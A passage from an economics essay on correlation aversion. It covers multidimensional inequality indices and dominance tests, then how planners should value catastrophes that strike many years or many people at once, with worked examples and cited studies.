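| Middle third | 35 / 30 | 30 / 40 | 35 / 30 |
| Top third | 25 / 10 | 35 / 30 | 40 / 60 |

Adding up A's figures minus B's from the top left corner gives −20 for the first cell, −15 when either the cell beside it or the cell below it is included, and −20 for the block of four. The total is zero once the block covers all the rows or all the columns. No total is positive, so A, where children's incomes depend less on their parents', has at least as much welfare for every u in the class. With u₁₂ = 0, mobility would make no difference to welfare, and with u₁₂ > 0, mobility would reduce welfare.

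Dominance often cannot rank real distributions. *Multidimensional poverty and inequality* (Aaberge and Brandolini, 2014) cites comparisons of child poverty in Vietnam, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo in which neither distribution dominates the other. Atkinson and Bourguignon also define a narrower class of utility functions, which adds the conditions u₁₁ ≤ 0, u₂₂ ≤ 0, u₁₁₂ ≥ 0, u₁₂₂ ≥ 0 and u₁₁₂₂ ≤ 0. The test for this class uses running totals of the shares, so a society can do worse at some lines and still dominate if it does sufficiently better at lower ones.

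More comparisons succeed this way, but the extra sign conditions are hard to defend. They include Eeckhoudt and colleagues' cross-prudence and cross-temperance conditions, applied to populations instead of gambles, and few people have firm views about them. Muller tries to justify them by arguing that society should spread harmful shocks across people instead of letting them fall on the same person. Using conditions like these, Muller finds that welfare from income and education in Egypt improved continually in the early 2000s.

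### Kolm's averaging principle

Kolm's 1977 paper was about dispersion. Its central principle is that inequality must not rise when people's bundles of attributes are averaged using the same weights for income and health. In the stratified society, averaging moves both people towards (2.5, 2.5). It cannot produce the mixed society, because every average of (4, 4) and (1, 1) contains as much income as health. Kolm's principle therefore doesn't rank the two societies.

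Neither of these ideas implies the other. The function √(xy) is concave in income and health together, so averaging never lowers its total across people, yet that total is higher in the stratified society. Conversely, the function from Beccacece's plant-disease example is correlation-averse, but averaging sometimes lowers its total.

Aaberge and Brandolini point out that it makes little sense to speak of transferring health from one person to another, organ transplants aside. But turning the stratified society into the mixed one requires moving only three units of income from the healthy person to the ill one.

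### Indices that respond to correlation

An index assigns every society a number, so it can rank pairs that a dominance test leaves unranked. Kai-yuen Tsui brought aversion to correlation into the design of inequality indices in 1999. As Aaberge and Brandolini describe the principle, a distribution becomes socially worse if two people exchange attributes so that one ends up with the larger amount of everything and the other with the smaller. This exchange turns the mixed society into the stratified one.

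Foster and Lokshin observe that policymakers don't regularly use any index of multidimensional inequality, possibly because the existing ones are too complicated. Their own index, published by the World Bank, is much simpler. Each person i gets a score

sᵢ = c₁xᵢ₁ + … + c_d xᵢ_d, with cⱼ = νⱼ/μⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the person's level of attribute j, νⱼ is the importance policymakers give to that attribute, and μⱼ is its average in a base year. The index M is the Gini coefficient of the scores. It also equals

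M = w₁G₁ + … + w_d G_d − R,

where Gⱼ is the Gini coefficient of attribute j, wⱼ is that attribute's share of the total score, and R is the amount by which M would rise if the same people came top in everything. With equal weights, M is 0.3 in the stratified society and 0 in the mixed one.

Foster and Lokshin applied the index to surveys of about 1,000 households in Azerbaijan, giving income a weight of one half and years of education and self-rated health a quarter each:

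| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Income Gini | 0.253 | 0.339 |
| Education Gini | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Health Gini | 0.166 | 0.159 |
| Weighted average of the three | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Reduction for imperfect alignment, R | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Multidimensional inequality, M | 0.144 | 0.230 |

Only about a tenth of the rise in M came from closer alignment between the dimensions. Roughly two thirds came from greater inequality within them, which a dashboard would have shown. The remaining quarter is harder to interpret. Average income grew by about 60%, which raised the share of income, the most unequal dimension, from 50% to 61% of the total score. This shift would have raised M even if everyone's income had grown at the same rate. The index also treats health ratings as quantities, so a rating of 4 counts as twice as much health as a rating of 2.

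Foster and Lokshin prove that an index that first scores each person and then measures the inequality of the scores can satisfy Kolm's principle only if the score is a weighted sum. For example, suppose the score is instead √(xy), and four people have (4, 1), (1, 4), (4, 1) and (1, 4). They all score 2, so there is no inequality. Averaging the first two people's bundles gives each of them (2.5, 2.5) and a score of 2.5, while the other two still score 2. The averaging has therefore increased inequality, which violates Kolm's principle.

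A weighted sum makes income and health perfect substitutes, like the two bank accounts earlier, so anyone who dislikes inequality in the total must also dislike correlation between income and health. An analyst who uses this index therefore assumes that the two are substitutes rather than complements.

### Substitutes or complements

If income and health are complements, so that u₁₂ is positive, measured welfare rises when the healthy are also the rich.

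Muller and Trannoy (2012), in *Multidimensional inequality comparisons*, defend the negative sign on the principle that it is good to compensate people in poor health with money, since society can't give them health directly. An extra unit of income must then add at least as much to welfare when it goes to the less healthy of two people with the same income, which means u₁₂ ≤ 0. They also assume that compensation matters most for the poor, since a rich person who is ill has a weaker claim than a poor one.

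These assumptions yield a fairly simple test, which compares two societies by the total income shortfall of people below both a poverty line and a health threshold. One society has at least as much welfare as the other if its total is no higher, whatever the line and threshold, and its distribution of health passes a standard one-dimensional welfare test.

One objection is that illness may reduce how much people benefit from money, as some evidence on serious injuries suggests. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would then give extra income to the healthy. In 1973, Amartya Sen treated a similar implication as a reason to reject utilitarianism, since it would give a disabled person less because of the disability.

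The objection runs together a fact about well-being and a judgement about its distribution. Let v(x, y) be a person's well-being and φ(v) its contribution to social welfare, with φ concave if the worse off have priority. Then

u₁₂ = φ′(v) v₁₂ + φ″(v) v₁v₂.

Even if v₁₂ is positive, strong enough priority for the worse off makes the expression negative. Suppose v is √(xy), so well-being is 4 and 1 in the stratified society and 2 and 2 in the mixed one. Adding up well-being favours the stratified society by 5 to 4. Adding up its logarithm gives a tie, and adding up −1/v favours the mixed society by −1 to −1.25. So the compensation argument can hold even if money does less for the ill, but only with enough priority for the worse off.

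The sign may also differ from one pair of attributes to another. In their 2003 paper on inequality between countries, Muller and Trannoy made u₁₂ negative or zero for income paired with health or education, but zero for health paired with education. They conceded that education might help people appreciate a longer life, but making the two complements would direct international health aid to the best-educated countries, which they found unacceptable. This is a reasonable way to choose a sign for an ethical index, but the sign then expresses a policy preference, which data could not confirm.

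Others leave the sign open. Aaberge and Brandolini describe a poverty index by François Bourguignon and Satya Chakravarty, which averages

[g₁^β + g₂^β]^(α/β)

over the population, where g₁ and g₂ are a person's proportional shortfalls from the income and health lines, or zero if there is no shortfall. More correlation raises measured poverty if α is greater than β and lowers it if α is smaller, and researchers have used the index on European data with several values of both.

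Official statistics differ on this point too. Ireland's measure of "consistent poverty" counts people who both have low incomes and lack basic items. The European Union's measure of people "at risk of poverty or social exclusion" counts those with at least one of several disadvantages. Suppose that 20% of people have low incomes and 20% lack basic items. If they are the same people, 20% have both problems and 20% have at least one. If the two groups don't overlap, 0% have both and 40% have at least one. Concentrating the same disadvantages on fewer people therefore raises a measure like Ireland's and lowers one like the EU's.

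Reporting results for both signs is a sensible precaution when a society has changed in several ways at once. But if two societies have the same marginal distributions and differ only in correlation, neither can rank higher under both signs, because any change that lowers the share of people below both lines raises the share below at least one.

### A planner choosing under risk

When the results of a policy are uncertain, a planner can treat each group's payoff as an attribute. Whitmeyer shows that the weights a planner gives the groups when payoffs are certain don't determine the planner's attitude to risk. The result covers planners who never object to making some group better off without making the others worse off, and whose rankings don't change when an unrelated risk is added to both options. Such a planner in effect evaluates each policy with many sets of welfare weights, adjusts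 each weighted total for risk, and averages the results. Choices among sure payoffs reveal only the average of those sets of weights.

Take two planners who both value sure payoffs to two groups at half the sum. The first always uses equal weights and then adjusts for risk. The second evaluates each group's risk separately and averages the two values. With the same moderate risk aversion, they value three policies as follows:

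| Policy | First planner | Second planner |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets ½ for certain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A coin toss decides which group gets 1 and which gets 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| A coin toss decides whether both groups get 1 or both get 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The first planner doesn't mind one group receiving everything, since the total is always the same, but dislikes both groups losing together. The second dislikes the risk to each group and doesn't care whether the groups win and lose together.

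Neither planner prefers the third policy to the second, and no risk-averse planner of Whitmeyer's kind would. A person must violate one of the conditions if they object so strongly to one group receiving everything that they would rather both groups get the same outcome.

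## From 1980: valuing catastrophes that strike many periods or many people at once

A catastrophic risk is a lottery in which many things can go wrong together, so correlation aversion seems especially relevant to it. The implications of that aversion depend on which losses occur together. These losses may be all the later years of a civilization that collapses, the lives of many people in a plane crash, or one person's life and the use of their wealth. Someone may dislike correlation in one of these cases and welcome it in another.

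### Losing many years at once

Harvey treats each period of a long plan as an attribute and cites aversion to "catastrophe" as a reason to be correlation averse across periods. As in Aumann's account, this attitude amounts to applying a strictly concave function to the weighted total value of all periods.

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, used this idea to study the risk that climate change makes civilization collapse. They assume that nothing the planner does beforehand affects life after the collapse, and they set utility from then on at zero. If consumption follows the path c and the collapse comes at time t, the usual additive utility is

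U(c, t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−θs) u(c_s) ds,

where θ is the rate at which the planner discounts utility merely because it comes later. Their alternative, a multiplicative utility, is

U(c, t) = [1 − exp(−ε ∫₀ᵗ u(c_s) ds)] / ε.

Here the planner has no such time preference, and ε measures aversion to risk in the total. As ε approaches zero, the formula becomes a plain undiscounted sum.

Suppose utility is 1 a year until the collapse, ε is 0.02 and θ is zero. A coin toss decides whether the collapse comes in year 10 or year 90. Under the additive form, this gamble is as good as a certain collapse in year 50. Under the multiplicative form, the average of e^(−0.2) and e^(−1.8) is about 0.492, which equals e^(−0.02t) when t is about 35. This planner would therefore accept a certain collapse around year 35, giving up almost 15 expected years to avoid a gamble in which the eight decades after year 10 either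 all happen or all fail to happen.

An impatient additive planner would make the same choice. With θ at 0.02, the discounted value of t years is (1 − e^(−0.02t))/0.02, which is also the multiplicative formula for this case. So if the standard of living is constant, we can't use choices among collapse dates to separate aversion to correlation from impatience.

Bommier and colleagues compare how much consumption the two planners would give up for a small reduction in the hazard rate μ, which is roughly the chance of collapse in a given year. They show that if consumption and the hazard rate are constant and both planners have the same overall discount rate, the multiplicative planner would give up 1 + θ/μ times as much as the other. With θ at 1.5% and μ at 0.1%, that is 16 times as much. The multiplicative planner would give up more because extra consumption matters less to this planner. Most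 of its benefit comes in futures that last a long time, and those already have a high total.

Their climate simulation makes the hazard depend on the stock of carbon in the atmosphere. In the mild scenario, tripling the pre-industrial stock raises the yearly risk of collapse to about 0.01%, and in the severe one to about 1%. A collapse leaves consumption 85% below its initial level. They set θ at 1.5% and chose ε so that the two planners would run the economy almost identically if emissions did not affect the hazard. Once emissions do affect it, the planners part ways:

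| | Mild hazard | Severe hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Additive planner | Hardly changes course | Waits some years before adopting cleaner technology |
| Multiplicative planner | Keeps the carbon stock at about twice the pre-industrial level or less | Diverts about 40% of output to cutting emissions from the start |

The additive planner's path under the severe hazard is close to the multiplicative planner's path under the mild one, so changing the utility function had about the same effect as multiplying the hazard by 100. The factor of 100 comes from the 2014 working paper. *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (2015), the journal version, calls the value of reducing the risk "much higher" in its abstract, which gives no multiple.

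The hundredfold effect depends heavily on the discount rate. When Bommier and colleagues lowered θ to 0.1% and recalibrated ε to match, the two planners chose very similar paths, mainly because the additive planner became much more cautious. Someone who already rejects discounting the welfare of later generations would therefore favour a similar climate policy without any correlation aversion. At conventional discount rates the choice of utility function still matters, including for milder disasters. *Optimal climate policy under tipping risk and temporal risk aversion* (2023) also finds that temporal risk aversion makes the optimal policy stricter, in a model where passing a climate tipping point permanently lowers productivity.

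Many models have no separate parameter for this aversion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much society should spend on AI safety research. It uses one parameter for both people's willingness to shift consumption over time and humanity's willingness to accept existential risk, and notes that this is a strong assumption.

### Losing many people at once

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less dispersed of two distributions of deaths with the same expected number. Their example is a president and vice president flying to the same ceremony. Suppose any flight has a 1% chance of crashing. If the two fly together, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they fly separately, there is a 1.98% chance that one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. Either way, each leader has a 1% risk of dying, and the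 expected number of deaths is 0.02. A catastrophe-averse planner would have them fly separately, although this raises the chance of at least one death from 1% to 1.99%.

A planner who adds up individual expected utilities, as John Harsanyi recommended in 1955, is indifferent between the two arrangements, because each leader's odds are the same in both and a sum is correlation neutral. Standard cost-benefit analysis is also neutral, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed amount of money. At $8 million per death, a figure the US Environmental Protection Agency has used, eliminating the crash risk is worth $160,000 whether the leaders fly together or apart.

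Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed in 2008 that the planner instead combine people's utilities with a multiplicative function. For two people whose utility is 1 if they live and 0 if they die, welfare is then the number of survivors, minus ε if both survive. A positive ε makes the planner catastrophe averse, but it can also lead the planner to override what everyone involved wants. Suppose the leaders could fly apart only in older planes with a 1.1% crash risk. Both would be safer together, but a planner with an ε above about 0.17 would separate them.

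Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness, as Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose two people must bear 20 percentage points of risk between them, and their risks are independent:

| | One death | Two deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person bears all 20 points | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Each bears 10 points | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |

Sharing the risk equally makes two deaths possible. In general, if the individual risks are p and q, the chance that both people die is pq, which is highest for a given total risk when p equals q. A planner who looks only at the number of deaths and always prefers equal risks must therefore be risk prone about that number.

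The conflict arises because the risks are independent. If the planner could draw lots so that each person had a 10% chance of dying but the two never died together, the risks would be equal and the distribution of deaths would be no more dispersed than when one person bears all the risk. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, credit Bernard and co-authors with showing in 2018 that the conflict may disappear when risks are interdependent.

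But planners often don't know how risks depend on each other. Blanchet and colleagues imagine three buildings in an earthquake zone. If the planner fully protects two and leaves the third to collapse, exactly one collapses. If each has a two-thirds chance of standing, the expected number of collapses is still one, but the actual number might be anything from zero to three, with unknown odds. They prove that, in Keeney's setting, more equal protection always increases this uncertainty about the total. A planner who dislikes unknown odds therefore faces a similar conflict with fairness, even if the risks aren't assumed to be independent.

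In 1968, Thomas Schelling described a family for whom correlation is desirable. Its four members must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If each takes a different plane, exactly one will die and three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all die and a 75% chance that none do. Each person's risk is 25% either way. Schelling argued that they should fly together, because this nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement.

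The leaders are substitutes because either can govern if the other dies, so the second survivor adds less than the first. The family members are complements because each person's life is better if the others are alive. A planner who only counts deaths misses this distinction, and no single attitude to dispersion is right for both groups.

### What people choose in surveys

Most people who answer survey questions about deaths do not appear to be catastrophe averse. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that put people in a planner's position. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the more dispersed distribution. Three show aversion and three are mixed. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about deaths on the London Underground. Two thirds thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and a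 fifth thought the single accident was worse.

An early exception is *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), which reports that a majority displayed catastrophe aversion. Given a choice between losing one unidentified person out of 100 for certain and exposing all 100 to independent 1% risks, 100 of the 118 subjects accepted the certain loss. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the independent risks.

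The count of 13 to 3 overstates the evidence for catastrophe acceptance, because some of the questions also involved fairness. Keller and Sarin asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would give everyone a 10% risk of dying, while giving all the serum to half the islanders would leave 50 people with a 5% risk and 50 with a 15% risk. All but one of the 53 subjects chose equal doses. This technically makes them catastrophe accepting, because the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 without them, but such a small difference is unlikely to have decided their choices. When Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, the answers almost perfectly matched the choices.

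Wording also affects these choices. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves exactly 200, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the options were worded as lives saved, 72% of subjects chose the certain result, but 78% chose the gamble when they were worded as deaths. James Druckman later gave subjects both descriptions at once, and 43% chose the certain result. The Rotterdam subjects in Attema and colleagues' experiment showed a similar reversal between gains and losses.

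Catastrophe aversion also seems to depend on the kind of accident. One study found it for nuclear accidents, which people dread and cannot control. Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents. Subjects' answers implied that the badness of an accident is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84, so an accident that kills 100 people would be about 48 times as bad as one that kills a single person. Some subjects explained that they held planners responsible for frequent small accidents but saw rare large ones as chance events. This explanation concerns blame and provides little evidence about whether deaths are worse when they happen together.

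The surveys are weak evidence about how society should treat global catastrophes. All the choices were hypothetical and unfamiliar to most people, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk. Respondents may also fail to grasp how much worse 1,000 deaths are than 100, which would make them look catastrophe accepting because of a mistake planners should not copy.

Some regulators are catastrophe averse anyway. Several European countries set a maximum frequency for accidents that kill at least a given number of people. If the maximum is a hundred times lower for accidents that kill ten times as many people, the regulator is giving extra weight to large accidents.

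### Extinction and survival

The simplest extension of Richard's correlation aversion gives no special reason to prevent extinction, even though extinction would destroy everything at once. Let survival s be 1 for the living and 0 for the dead, and let utility be u = s × w, where w is wealth, so that wealth is worthless to the dead. Suppose wealth is either 1 or 3. An even chance of living with 1 or dying with 3 has an expected utility of 0.5, while an even chance of living with 3 or dying with 1 has an expected utility of 1.5. This person prefers the second gamble and so is correlation seeking, which is sensible because they can use the money only if they live.

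They may still care a great deal about survival. Under the same formula, a given rise in the chance of living is worth more utility the richer they are. The pairing of wealth with survival therefore doesn't indicate how much someone would pay to avoid death, and the same is true of a civilization's prosperity and survival.

A planner can even be correlation averse across years and correlation seeking between prosperity and survival. Take Bommier and colleagues' multiplicative utility with a constant utility of u a year for t years. The cross derivative in u and t is

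(1 − εut) e^(−εut),

which is positive while total utility ut is below 1/ε. With ε at 0.02, a higher standard of living makes another year of survival more valuable until the total reaches 50, and less valuable after that.

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't determine whether deaths are worse when they happen together, either. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) argues that because rational people are risk averse, N deaths must be at least N times as bad for society as one death. But someone can dislike gambling with money and still prefer, like Schelling's family, that deaths happen together.

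A more secure reason to treat extinction differently is that it prevents future births. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a planner who adds up utilities discounts the future at a rate of approximately m + M − b, where m is the individual death rate, M is the yearly risk of extinction and b is the birth rate. If m and b are both 1%, births replace deaths, and with no risk of extinction the population lasts indefinitely. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction causes about as many expected deaths in the first year as the individual death rate does, but it limits humanity's expected future to about 100 years. The planner is neutral about correlation but still regards extinction as far worse than the same number of scattered deaths.

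How bad extinction is depends on the value of additional people. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, multiply average welfare by N^β, where N is the number of people who ever live. If β is 1, total welfare matters, and if β is 0, only the average does. Values in between make the planner averse to risk in the total population. For example, with β at one half and average welfare constant, an even chance of 100 billion or 400 billion people is as good as 225 billion for certain, although the gamble averages 250 billion. But a lower β also makes additional people count for less, so a planner who is more averse to this risk can be less concerned about extinction. In their climate model, a planner who prefers large populations usually favours the most ambitious policy.

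If the future might be bad, risk aversion can count against survival. Suppose the future's total value will be either 100 or −100, and immediate extinction has a value of zero. An additive planner prefers survival if the chance of the good future is above 50%, while a multiplicative planner with ε = 0.02 requires about 88%. In *Longtermism, risk and extinction*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant accepts that a sufficiently risk-averse donor should favour extinction but rejects the claim that donors should favour it whatever their attitude to risk.

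### More than one catastrophe

Even a planner who has settled all these questions can't value catastrophes one at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, found that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe that would be worth averting on its own. Suppose averting any one of six threats alone would be worth 20% of national income and cost 18%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test, but together they would cost 108% of national income.

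There can also be an opposite effect, because averting one catastrophe is worth more if another is not about to happen anyway. Suppose two independent hazards each bring a 1% yearly risk of collapse. With utility at 1 a year and ε at 0.02, the multiplicative planner's expected utility is 1/(μ + 0.02), where μ is the combined hazard. Removing one hazard raises expected utility from 25 to about 33.3, and removing both raises it to 50. An analyst who valued each removal as if the other hazard would remain, and then added the results, would estimate a total gain of about 16.7, when the actual gain is 25.
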